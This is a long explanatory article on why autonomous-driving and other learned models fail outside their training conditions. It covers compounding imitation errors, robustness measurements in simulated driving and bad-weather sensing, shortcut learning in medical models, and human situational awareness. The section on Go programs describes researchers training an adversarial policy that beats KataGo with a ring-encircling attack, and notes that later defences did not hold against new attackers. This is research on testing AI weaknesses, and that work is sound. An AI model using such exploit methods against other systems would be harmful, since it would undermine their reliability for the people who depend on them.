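Causal confusion becomes visible only when the model's own actions affect its inputs. This feedback can also turn small errors into large ones, even in a model that relies on the right features. A short calculation shows how large this drift, described in the first section, can become.

Suppose a trip has *T* steps, and the model has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step as long as it stays in situations that the human expert also met. In the worst case, one mistake takes the car somewhere unfamiliar, and every later step is also a mistake. A first mistake at step 1 then costs *T* steps, a first mistake at step 2 costs *T* − 1, and so on. The probability that the first mistake comes at any given step is at most ε, so

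expected mistakes ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1)/2

With an error rate of 0.0001 per step over 1,000 steps (100 seconds at ten steps per second), this comes to about 50 mistakes. If each mistake affected only its own step, the expected number would be 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows with the square of the number of steps, T. In its usual form, the bound is at most T²ε extra mistakes per trip on average, or 100 in this example. This is twice the figure above because their ε is an average over the whole trip, so the mistakes may all come at the start. In that case, one trip in ten goes wrong at the first step, and each of those trips contains 1,000 mistakes.

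Nine trips in ten contain no mistakes, so an average of 100 would misrepresent a typical trip. A test of a few dozen trips might therefore show mostly perfect driving and a few complete failures. Only a closed-loop test could reveal the problem, because the model's error on recorded data would be just 0.0001.

The remedy is to train the model on the situations it reaches itself. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a method for this called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". Engineers first train a model on expert demonstrations and let it drive. For each situation the model reached, the expert then records the action they would have taken. The engineers add these examples to the data, retrain the model and repeat.

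If the resulting model has an error of ε in the situations it actually reaches, its extra cost is at most

u × T × ε

where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert could always recover at a total cost of one step, *u* is 1 and the expected cost in the example falls from 100 to 0.1. If recovery costs ten steps, it is 1. But if a single mistake can ruin the whole trip, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound returns to 100. Training on recovery cannot help a car that has already gone off a bridge.

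The comparison also depends on where ε is measured. The quadratic bound uses the model's error in situations the expert encounters, while the linear bound uses its error in situations the model itself encounters. An error of 0.0001 may be harder to achieve in the model's own situations, which include awkward positions that a careful driver would avoid.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game in which a kart could fall off a floating track. A simple model learned to steer the kart from small, coarse images. Training it on more laps of ordinary human driving did not reduce its falls, because the laps were much alike and contained little about recovery. With DAgger, it almost never fell after five rounds of training and did not fall after fifteen. In a second game, *Super Mario Bros.*, a model trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always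 jumped from some distance away and so never demonstrated how to get free.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes DAgger as a standard method against compounding errors. Its drawback on public roads is that an imperfect model has to drive into dangerous situations before the expert can label them. Engineers can run this step in simulation or with a safety driver, and newer training methods also address this problem.

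### Later theory on when errors compound

The contrast between quadratic and linear growth is less sharp than it looked in 2010. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain behaviour cloning can also achieve linear growth without further help from the expert. Their method trains the model with the logarithmic loss, which heavily penalises giving a low probability to the action the expert took.

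Their argument counts whole trips instead of single steps. Let *p* be the probability that a new trip contains any departure from what the expert would have done. One departure can lead to mistakes on at most *T* steps, so the expected loss is at most *pT*. Under their assumptions, *p* shrinks as the number of demonstrated trips grows and does not depend on trip length. For a fixed number of demonstrations, the bound on the loss is therefore proportional to *T*. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result, which starts from a given error rate per step. The new result means that longer trips need not require as many extra demonstrations as people had thought, but it does not make a given error rate safer. In the example above, *p* is about 10 percent and the bound is still about 100 mistakes.

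The linear result depends on strong assumptions. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation, the model must use one rule throughout the trip, and the class of models must contain the expert's exact behaviour. If a human driver reacts to a siren that a camera-based model cannot hear, no setting of the model's parameters will reproduce what the driver does. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tested imitation in tasks where the model received only part of the relevant information. Errors grew strongly with task length under behaviour cloning and less under DAgger. The paper concluded that a mismatch between expert and model may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of demonstrations. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) found that when the model cannot represent the expert, there is little hope in the worst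 case that a computationally efficient change to the training method will remove the dependence of errors on task length.

Whether interactive training does better than behaviour cloning also depends on how researchers count the expert's work. Foster and colleagues counted whole trips and found that interactive training has no general advantage. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) counted individual labelled situations and proved that interactive training can do better if mistakes are easy to recover from. The expert can label only the few seconds in which the model went wrong and skip the rest of the trip.

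Steering raises a further problem because it is continuous. A model that chooses between "brake" and "do not brake" can match the expert exactly, but a steering angle will always be slightly off. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can then grow exponentially with the number of steps. For example, if a car's deviation from its path grows by 1 percent at each step, an initial deviation of a tenth of a millimetre becomes about two metres after 1,000 steps.

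This can happen even in a system that is stable by itself, where disturbances die away if nobody interferes. The proof uses two systems that look alike in the expert's demonstrations but need different corrections. A smooth, predictable model that imitates the expert closely will make one of them unstable, because the data doesn't show which one it is controlling. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing led to smaller long-run errors than using any of the learned models.

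The same work finds that plain behaviour cloning keeps compounding errors under control if the expert's demonstrations are varied enough to cover the area around the usual path. More complex models can also help, including models that choose several actions at a time. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both remedies. Choosing ten actions at a time would reduce 1,000 decisions to 100, but if those ten actions take a second, a car cannot react to a worker who steps out during that second. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recorded demonstrations can rule out exponential growth in errors.

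### Why failure outside the data is not inevitable

None of these results implies that a model must fail in situations missing from its training data. Ben-David and colleagues give an upper limit on the error, so the actual error can be zero even when the limit is 100 percent. The results on compounding errors concern worst cases, and a car that drifts slightly in its lane may well return to the middle. In the test with stars and moons, a network that had learned to identify the objects by shape would have passed even with the objects in corners where it had never seen them.

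The experiments also include partial successes. When D'Amour and colleagues applied their benchmark's strongest brightness change to the test images, the larger model's average accuracy fell only from 86.2 to 72.3 percent. A model that had only memorised its training images could not have reached this accuracy.

The theory implies that a good score inside the training conditions does not guarantee a good score outside them. A model that has learned to follow cones and one that has learned to follow the car in front can have the same record on a busy motorway. Because of underspecification, both could come from the same design, data and engineers. Therefore, only testing each trained version in changed conditions can show whether it has a partial general skill.

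## How far performance falls when conditions change

Theory allows anything from no loss of performance to complete failure outside the training conditions, so researchers have to measure the loss. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) measured it for models that steer from camera images. They changed a single condition, held the rest fixed and let the model drive.

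### Five factors in simulated driving

The driving situations in the study vary in five factors: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time of day (day or night) and the other agents (cars or animals). The distance between two situations is the number of factors on which they differ. A city at night with animals is three changes away from a rural road by day with cars, if the season and weather are the same.

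The models drove in VISTA, a simulator that takes recordings of real drives and redraws the camera view to match where the model steers. The researchers trained most models on 14 recorded drives on dry rural roads on summer days, then ran 100 episodes in each test condition. An episode counted as a success if it lasted the full 200 steps, or 6.7 seconds at 30 steps per second. Events such as a collision or leaving the road ended it early.

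The plain models included a small convolutional network and a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate. In other versions, a pretrained foundation model (DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2) converted the image into features, and the researchers trained only a small transformer on top of it.

| Model | Mean success outside training conditions | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Time per decision |
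|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.4% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | about 7 ms |
| Vision transformer | 57.2% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 17 ms |
| Transformer with DINO | 84.0% | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | about 40 ms |
| Transformer with CLIP | 86.4% | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | about 67 ms |
| Transformer with BLIP-2 | 88.5% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | about 2,355 ms |

The convolutional network and the plain transformer both succeeded in every episode in their training condition, so those scores could not predict that one would do much better than the other after a single change.

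The foundation models are more robust but slower. At 30 images per second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. The plain transformer can process each image in that time, while the versions with DINO and CLIP are somewhat too slow on the study's hardware. BLIP-2 needs more than two seconds per decision, in which time a car at 95 km/h travels about 62 metres.

Averaged over the models, moving from rural roads to the city reduced success by about 31 percent, and so did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by about 10 percent, and moderate rain by about 7 percent. Moving from summer to autumn reduced it by about 10 percent, and from summer to spring by about 15 percent.

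Individual models could differ widely from these averages. With BLIP-2, performance fell by only 8 points on rural roads in the dark, but by 39 points in the city by day. The pretrained features largely solved the problem of darkness, but the model still did worse than average in the city.

Moving to the city at night reduced performance by 29 percent on average, slightly less than either change alone. Adding the two separate effects would have given a drop of about 62 percent. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting may restore some of the edges that a model needs at night. VISTA replays real drives, so another possible explanation is that the night recordings followed easier streets than the day recordings.

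Other combinations reduced success far more. When the season changed from spring to summer and the time from day to night, success fell by 81 percent. That figure isn't directly comparable with averages that include stronger models, because it comes from the study's only spring-trained model, a plain transformer trained on five recorded drives.

The foundation-model versions' averages in the table also rise at the third change. For BLIP-2, this is because the averages for one and two changes each include a city in dry daylight, and no condition with three changes does. The study's results for each condition show that the model succeeded in only about 60 percent of episodes in those two daylight city conditions. Without them, its average success rate falls steadily, from 96 percent with one change to 92 percent with two and 90 percent with three.

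Mallak and Maalouf report that training on 14 recorded drives instead of 5 raised mean success by 11.8 points, but the 5 drives were from spring and the 14 from summer. With five summer drives the mean was already 52.4 percent, so adding more summer drives raised it by 4.8 points. They also report that a model trained in winter snow succeeded in 98 percent of episodes when one factor changed, but only one of the test conditions they list differs from winter snow in a single factor. That condition replaces cars with animals, which is among the mildest changes in the study.

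Because the episodes are short, even the best scores look better than they would on a road. If an 88.5 percent chance of success applied independently to each 6.7 seconds, the model would get through a minute only a third of the time. A policy that held the wheel straight might also complete some of these episodes, so the convolutional network's 40 percent may reflect little skill. The policies are small, and redrawn recordings can approximate a real road only near the path the recording car took. The percentages are therefore better evidence of which changes hurt these models than of how a commercial system would perform.

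### From city streets to 90 km/h

Unfamiliar conditions can also be easier than those in training. In *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Ceresini, Pirazzoli and colleagues trained a planner on about 35 simulated hours of driving on streets, junctions and roundabouts in Parma, at an average speed of 23 km/h. They then tested it, without further training, on motorway segments at up to 90 km/h and on city streets from other parts of the map.

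The planner takes as input an overhead picture of the other road users, the drivable area, the car's route and any stop lines or traffic lights. Using flow matching, it starts with a neutral sequence of controls and refines it in ten small steps into a plan for the next 3.2 seconds. The car carries out only the first action of each plan, and the planner makes a new plan 20 times a second.

The planner collided in 3.75 percent of episodes in familiar kinds of scene and 2.75 percent in unfamiliar ones. It stayed within the drivable area in 93.75 percent of familiar episodes and 98 percent of unfamiliar ones, and completed about 98 percent of the route in both. There were only 100 unfamiliar episodes, so the difference in collisions amounts to about one episode.

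Ceresini and colleagues attribute the slightly better motorway results mainly to simpler scenes, since motorways have no tight turns and fewer close encounters. They also saw the car struggle to stay in the centre of its lane at high speed. The results therefore don't rule out a loss of performance from unfamiliar conditions. Measuring that loss would require comparing this planner with one trained on motorways, using the same motorway scenes. If the motorway-trained planner collided in 0.5 percent of episodes, for example, this planner would be more than five times as likely to collide, even though it did better on the motorway than in the city.

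The result is still some evidence of a partial general skill. The overhead picture encodes speed as brightness, so at 90 km/h the planner received values that were absent from its training, and it kept driving sensibly. But the simulator gave it the exact position of every road user, with no sensor noise and nothing hidden from view, so the test excluded the changes in light and scenery that reduced performance so much in VISTA.

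The picture also extends only 96 metres ahead. The planner can brake at no more than 3 metres per second squared, so the car needs about 104 metres to stop from 90 km/h. However well trained, the planner could not stop the car in time for a stationary obstacle that first appeared at the far edge of the picture.

### Cameras, lidar and radar in bad weather

Moderate rain did little harm in VISTA, where the models mainly had to follow a road. Weather can matter much more when a model has to locate other cars with real sensors. The K-Radar dataset contains 58 sequences recorded from a car with cameras, lidar and radar, in conditions from clear to heavy snow. *RADE-Net* (2026) compares detectors on this dataset by average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding the labelled cars and penalises false detections. The table gives one detector for each combination of sensors.

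| Sensors | Normal | Fog | Rain | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar (Voxel-RCNN) | 81.8 | 48.8 | 47.1 | 37.2 |
| Camera and lidar (MixedFusion) | 84.5 | 53.3 | 55.3 | 44.9 |
| Camera and radar (DPFT) | 55.7 | 63.1 | 49.0 | 50.5 |
| Radar (RTNH) | 49.9 | 52.8 | 42.0 | 44.5 |

Lidar's score falls by more than half between normal weather and heavy snow, while radar's falls by about a tenth. Lidar is much the better detector on a clear day but the weaker one in heavy snow, so an engineer who compared them only in clear weather would choose the wrong one for heavy snow.

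The table has no row for the camera alone. *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (2025), which used version 2.0 of the K-Radar benchmark, reports a camera-only score of 5.9 in normal weather and 2.8 under cloud, but reports no score for fog, rain or snow. A single camera does not measure distance, so it is weak at this task even in normal weather. *Weather-Robust Scene Semantics with Vision-Aligned 4D Radar* (2026) measured detection by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real objects found with the share of reported objects that were real. The camera scored 0.04 in fog and 0.07 in light snow, while both radar models scored above 0.44 in all conditions.

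In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) write that fewer lidar and radar signals return in bad weather, which may leave only a few measured points on a car. Rain and snow also settle on the camera lens. The picture is completely obscured, with no objects visible, in 9 of the 58 K-Radar sequences and partly obscured in another 28. When Park and colleagues added a camera to two existing lidar and radar systems, detection improved in normal weather, but in bad weather the camera helped little or even made detection worse. They then trained a network to estimate which parts of the picture were reliable, which improved average precision by up to 7.4 points over lidar and radar alone.

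These losses differ from those in VISTA because K-Radar's training data also include bad weather. Heavy snow can therefore halve a detector's score even when the detector was trained on it. More recordings of snow may help a model make better use of a few lidar points, but they cannot help it detect a car that is missing from the sensor data.

Scores from different weather are not strictly comparable either. *DinoRADE* (2026) notes that radar detectors can do slightly better in bad weather than in normal weather, and attributes this to differences in the labelled objects and their distances. In *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion*, even lidar scores higher in fog (67.8) than in normal weather (38.5), although fog does not improve lidar sensing. Comparing sensors within the same weather is safer. In that study, lidar's lead over radar shrinks from 25 points in normal weather to 5 in heavy snow,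 and in the *RADE-Net* comparison a lead of 32 points becomes a deficit of 7.

### When accuracy inside predicts accuracy outside

Testing every model in every condition is expensive, so it would help if performance in familiar conditions predicted performance elsewhere. For many changes in image recognition it does. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models of many designs and tested each on data like its training data and on data from somewhere else. In most cases the two accuracies lay close to a line:

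Φ⁻¹(A_out) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(A_in) + b

A_in and A_out are the accuracies inside and outside the training distribution, and *a* and *b* are constants for a given change of conditions. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent. It turns an accuracy of 50 percent into 0, 84 percent into about 1, and 97.7 percent into about 2.

The line accounted for 99.6 percent of the variation between models on this scale for a newly collected version of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. It accounted for 98.4 percent for satellite images from later years and 88.1 percent for animal photographs from cameras in new places. These relationships are far more regular than we would expect from the bound of Ben-David and colleagues.

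The line still implies a loss. If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0, a model with 95 percent accuracy inside its training distribution has about 87.5 percent outside it, and one with 99 percent has about 94.8 percent. The stronger model stays ahead and loses fewer points, but its error rate grows about fivefold, while the weaker model's error rate grows to two and a half times its original level.

Miller and colleagues also varied the amount of training data on one standard image benchmark, from 1 to 80 percent of the full set. With more data, models became more accurate under both the original and the changed conditions, and the same line still related the two accuracies. By analogy, more training on ordinary motorways would make a self-driving car better at roadworks, at a rate determined by how the two settings differ. This fits the view that competence is partly a general skill, at least for changes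 where accuracy follows such a line.

A change of conditions can affect all models in nearly the same way if it is unrelated to what they have learned. The mathematical argument for this represents two classes as two round clouds of points and the change as a push on the clouds in a random direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to whatever direction a model uses to separate the classes, so the push has nearly the same effect on every model. The argument does not cover changes that remove or reverse a shortcut the models have learned.

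### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found that the linear relationship between accuracy in familiar and new conditions clearly failed on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to test breast cancer detection. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently. Among models with 95 percent accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new one ranged from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent. The relationship also weakened when random noise was added to ordinary photographs. A straight line then explained only 44 percent of the variation between models, compared with 93 percent when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs.

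In other cases, the line slopes downwards. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on the tissue images and retrained the last layer of each for different lengths of time. Within nearly every network, the versions that did slightly better at familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. They found the same tendency to some extent in four of five other datasets. Earlier researchers could miss it because they compared fully trained models of different designs and ignored partly trained versions.

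Developers usually keep the version of a model that scores best on familiar data. If versions that score higher on familiar data tend to score lower after conditions change, this habit discards the ones that would do best after the change. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, together with many irrelevant features, can be enough to produce this negative relationship. Large driving datasets probably contain both, but this doesn't establish that driving models show the same pattern.

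Researchers have also tried to predict the loss without labelled data from the new conditions. Baek and colleagues found that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows the same line. Engineers could therefore estimate accuracy by measuring agreement on unlabelled images. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) reports that shortcuts disrupt this relationship, leaving agreement higher than accuracy. Models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes, so the method overestimates their accuracy.

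### Medical models in new hospitals

The best-known medical example is a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained it on X-rays from two American hospital systems (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, 2018). On new X-rays from the same two systems, it ranked a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it 93.1% of the time. At a third system, it did so 81.5% of the time.

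Part of the first score reflected where the X-rays came from rather than what they showed about the lungs. About 34 percent of the X-rays from one hospital system showed pneumonia, against about 1 percent from the other, so a rule based only on an X-ray's source would have scored 0.861.

By 2025, researchers had much larger collections of chest X-rays and could test whether an acceptable average at a new hospital hides failures. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models on four collections to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, models that were more accurate in the old setting also tended to be more accurate in the new one, with a correlation of 0.86. But on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77 percent of the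 total, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that models that did better in the old setting tended to do worse on these images.

The researchers had searched for images that would produce a negative correlation. To check that the result did not depend on the models used in the search, they measured the correlation with a separate group of models. It stayed negative even when the two groups had different designs. The correlation remained positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the result.

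Models that improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs, or with an enlarged heart or central chest. A hospital that chose the model with the best average performance could therefore get a worse one for these patients. One of the researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi, told MIT EECS in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A correlation of −0.60 describes a tendency across many models and does not by itself mean that the best model on average ranks last, but it is reason enough to check each group of patients separately.

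Newer models that combine images and language did not show the reversal when Salaudeen and colleagues tested them without further training. On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.94. This may not be a sign of robustness, because the models had no special training on either setting and both may have been equally unfamiliar. Their original training may instead have included data from both, since many of the collections are public.

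### Go programs and unusual play

In Go, the rules, the board and the aim stay the same, and only the opponent's style changes. KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, learned by playing millions of games against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

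The attacking program loses to human amateurs at Go. It lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not detect the threat until it is too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo, without computer help during play.

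KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. Tseng and colleagues tested broader defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2025): training on hand-made positions, training repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing the convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained attacker. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably used variants of the same ring.

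Attackers searched deliberately for these positions, whereas the snow and road crews that a car encounters are not chosen to make it fail. The 97 percent figure therefore does not estimate how often KataGo would lose to ordinary opponents. It does show that a system can be superhuman on average and still make a mistake that an amateur can learn to exploit, and that patching the known examples may leave the underlying weakness in place.

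### Which changes cost most

The largest losses come from changes that remove information or make a learned cue misleading. Heavy snow leaves lidar with too few points, and a model that relied on recognising the hospital can't use that cue in a new one. In VISTA, city and night driving hurt most models' performance, while moderate rain, which left the shape of the road visible, had little effect. The planner from Parma received only shapes and speeds as input, and it could handle roads much faster than any in its training. The loss depends on the task, the sensors and the cues the model has learned, so it is hard to predict from how different the conditions look to a person.

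A single robustness score averages over such changes, so it depends on which conditions the testers include. The BLIP-2 model's average of 88.5 percent gives equal weight to 15 conditions. A city taxi might spend 60 percent of its time in dry daylight, 30 percent in dry darkness and 10 percent in daytime rain. Based on the study's summer results for each condition, its expected success rate would be about 70 percent per episode. A rural service that drives 60 percent of the time on dry summer days, 30 percent on summer nights and 10 percent on autumn days would have an expected success rate of about 97 percent.

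Scores based on the size of the drop can also mislead because a model that drives badly everywhere has a success rate that can't fall much further. Mallak and Maalouf tested a transformer that received 16 successive images and a version that received one. After one change in conditions, success fell from 61.0 to 60.5 percent with 16 images and from 100 to 63.3 percent with one. The 16-image version drove worse both before and after the change, but it would rank as far more robust if judged by the drop.

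## Human situational awareness at the wheel

The UN rules of 2026 set a competent human driver as the benchmark for driving systems, and at Levels 2 and 3 a human driver is also the backup when the system reaches its limits. Both roles depend on people's ability to make sense of unfamiliar scenes. People can usually do this, but their competence has limits, which they may reach sooner after an hour of watching a car drive itself.

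### Endsley's three levels in one scene

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway. A lorry brakes 60 metres ahead in the right-hand lane, and a row of cones closes that lane beyond the lorry.

The driver has to perceive the brake lights, the cones and the shrinking gap, and comprehend that together they mean the lorry's lane is ending, so it must merge or stop. The driver then has to project what will happen in the next few seconds, when the lorry moves into the middle lane at perhaps 60 km/h. A driver who has foreseen this lifts off the accelerator before the lorry signals.

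If the lorry has slowed to 60 km/h, the car gains about 11 metres on it every second and will reach it in 5.4 seconds. A driver who reacts only when the lorry crosses the line, three seconds later, has 27 metres and 2.4 seconds left.

In *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley (1995) treats attention and working memory (the few items a person can hold in mind at once) as critical limits on situational awareness. A driver cannot watch the mirror, the traffic cones and a lorry at the same moment. Mental models, which are long-term knowledge of how things work, reduce the load. For example, knowing what lorries do when their lane runs out allows a driver to understand the scene from two or three cues. Goals direct attention. A driver who wants the next exit is already watching the right-hand lane, while one looking for a chance to overtake may be checking the left-hand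 mirror when the lorry brakes.

The driver can therefore go wrong at any level. They may look in the mirror for too long, or see the brake lights but assume that the lorry is slowing for an exit. A driver who understands the closure may still expect the lorry to wait for a gap. Wickens (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, separates awareness from the decision that follows it. A driver who correctly foresees the merge, for example, may still decide to accelerate to get past the lorry first.

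### Freezing the simulation to ask questions

Researchers can test awareness directly with the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). They freeze a driving simulation without warning, blank the screens and question the driver, then compare the answers with the simulator's record. In a scene with a braking lorry, they might ask which lane the lorry was in (perception), why it was braking (comprehension) and where it would be in five seconds (projection).

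Scores need some care, because drivers can guess. With three lanes to choose from, a driver who has no idea will be right a third of the time. If a fraction *k* of drivers know the answer and the rest guess, the share of correct answers is

k + (1 − k)/3

A score of 60 percent then means that only 40 percent of the drivers knew where the lorry was. The method also depends on memory, so a driver who responded to the lorry without thinking about it may not report it afterwards. After a few questions, drivers may also start watching for what they expect to be asked about next.

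Pandey (2021), in *Buzz Buzz*, put SAGAT questions to people who were playing *Fruit Ninja* on a phone while a simulated Level 4 car drove. Some wore an armband that vibrated in a different pattern for each of five events: an accident, a traffic jam, roadworks, an animal on the road and a closed road. In a preliminary test, 14 students had ten minutes to learn seven patterns and then identified them while playing. They recognised 79.6 percent of the patterns with the device Pandey went on to use, and 85.7 percent after he dropped the two they found hardest.

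In the main experiment, people with the vibrations answered more questions correctly than people without them, looked up at the road less often, and scored about as well in the game. Pandey concludes that vibrations can maintain awareness during automated driving. The result may be narrower. Someone who has learned that one pattern means roadworks can answer "roadworks" without looking at the road, but the pattern doesn't convey which lane is closed or whether a lorry is about to merge. Participants also never had to take over, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra awareness would have helped them drive.

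### Does the concept explain anything?

Suppose a car hits a lorry, and an investigator attributes the crash to the driver's loss of situational awareness. If her only evidence for that loss is the crash itself, her explanation is circular.

Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, published in the same year as Endsley's theory, accepted the term as a description of a phenomenon that draws attention to how people and their surroundings interact. But he warned that treating awareness as a thing inside the head that causes good performance risks making the concept the cause of itself. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticised common-sense explanations in the study of human error more broadly. They argued that such explanations replace one label with another, resist falsification and spread to situations they were never meant to cover. Their main example was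 complacency about automation, but Carsten and Vanderhaegen (2015), in *Situation Awareness*, say they also targeted lack of situational awareness. Dekker later added that the term encourages investigators to blame individuals and ignore faults in the system around them.

Endsley replied in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that the criticisms of her model rest on misreadings of it. In a separate reply to Dekker, summarised by Carsten and Vanderhaegen, she defended situation awareness as a distinct concept, backed by theory, that helps identify ways to improve a design. She argued that using the concept does not imply that the operator is at fault.

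Measurement answers the charge of circularity better than definitions do. If researchers freeze the simulation and question the driver before the lorry merges, the score does not depend on whether the driver later hits the lorry. Low scorers might drive as well as high scorers, so the claim that awareness helps can be disproved. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, several of them military, in which awareness predicted performance. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the term is merely a label. But a count of positive studies omits those that found no link, and a link would not establish that awareness improves performance. Experience may help a driver both answer the questions and avoid the lorry.

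The three levels are safest when used as a set of questions that a driver can answer correctly or incorrectly. The phrase "loss of awareness" explains very little when it is applied in hindsight in an accident report. Such questions also suit machines, and researchers have built similar tests for them.

### How people cope with unfamiliar scenes

Drivers can often handle a situation they have never seen because they know a lot about things other than driving. A person who has never seen a mattress on a motorway still knows that mattresses are soft, that they can fall off roof racks, and that an owner who has lost one may be walking back to fetch it.

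Human drivers read each other's intentions. At a lane closure, a lorry driver who glances repeatedly in the mirror probably wants to move over, and a driver in the next lane can flash the headlights to offer a gap. This works because each driver knows roughly what the other wants.

Drivers can also be cautious, which requires very little understanding of the scene. A driver who cannot work out where the cones lead only needs to notice the confusion and slow down. Under firm braking on a dry road, a car needs about 55 metres to stop from 100 km/h but only about 14 from 50 km/h.

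Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that engineers have long treated variation in how people work as a defect, although this flexibility lets people handle situations that designers did not foresee. They cite a study of anaesthetists who reconfigured a new monitoring display before every operation because they could not otherwise follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Hollnagel and Dekker also cite evidence that departing from a procedure can be safer than following it in situations it was not written for. A driver who follows traffic cones across a solid painted line is likewise departing from a rule that does not fit the situation.

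### Cummings's argument about top-down reasoning

Mary Cummings, an engineer who later advised the American road safety regulator, argues in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021) that machine learning lacks the top-down reasoning that lets people handle incomplete information. Cognitive scientists distinguish bottom-up reasoning, which builds a picture of the world from the senses, from top-down reasoning, which uses expectations to fill in what the senses miss. When snow covers part of a lane marking, a driver infers the rest from the visible pieces. A driver who sees the edge of a red sign behind a branch knows that it is a stop sign.

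She then ranks driving tasks by uncertainty. Staying between two clear lines takes skill, stopping at a visible sign means following a rule, recognising the half-hidden sign takes knowledge, and sorting out several contradictory signs takes expert judgement. Each step needs more top-down reasoning. Machine learning, in her view, supplies only the bottom-up half, so it does well on sunny days and well-marked roads. It fails as uncertainty grows, and collecting more examples fixes one gap at a time.

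One of Cummings's cases is a driverless shuttle that met a lorry reversing slowly towards it. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to back up, as a human driver would have done, but it stayed where it was and they collided. Cummings attributes this to the shuttle's inability to understand what the lorry driver intended, but she also notes that it could not drive in reverse. A human at the controls might have understood the lorry driver's intention and still have been unable to back out of the way.

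IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* describes two crashes that complicate the argument that self-driving systems lack expectations. In March 2023, a driverless taxi from the company Cruise ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to Cruise, the car's model had predicted the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and it rejected the lidar data that had located the bus correctly. In June 2022, another Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn because it predicted that an oncoming car would turn too, although that car was going too fast to do so. The oncoming car hit the Cruise car, and passengers in both were injured. In both crashes, the system gave too much weight to a wrong expectation.

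Comparing humans with machines also depends on what counts as experience. Cummings writes that humans fill in missing information with little or no previous experience, whereas an algorithm needs tens of thousands of images. But a new driver of 18 has spent years walking, cycling and riding in the passenger seat, and has seen many half-hidden objects. Part of the human advantage may therefore come from broad experience rather than a separate kind of reasoning. If so, pretraining on broad data should give a machine some of the same advantage. In the VISTA simulations, models with pretrained features coped far better with darkness and new scenery than models without them.

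Her argument is strongest on causes. A model can learn that brake lights and cones go together with merging lorries without representing why, and it would then have no guidance when the lane ends at a fallen tree. The National Academies take a similar view but treat the problem as a research goal. They write that AI systems will need causal models and ways of handling missing data to project how a situation will develop. Neither work establishes that a trained network cannot acquire these, and both predate the driving systems now on the road.

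### Where human drivers fail

Human drivers also fail in conditions they are not used to. In fog with 50 metres of visibility, a driver who takes a second and a half to react can stop within that distance from about 65 km/h, but needs about 97 metres from 100 km/h. Many people still drive too fast for the fog, some of them to keep the tail lights ahead in view. When one car stops, the drivers behind, who have made the same misjudgement, run into it in turn.

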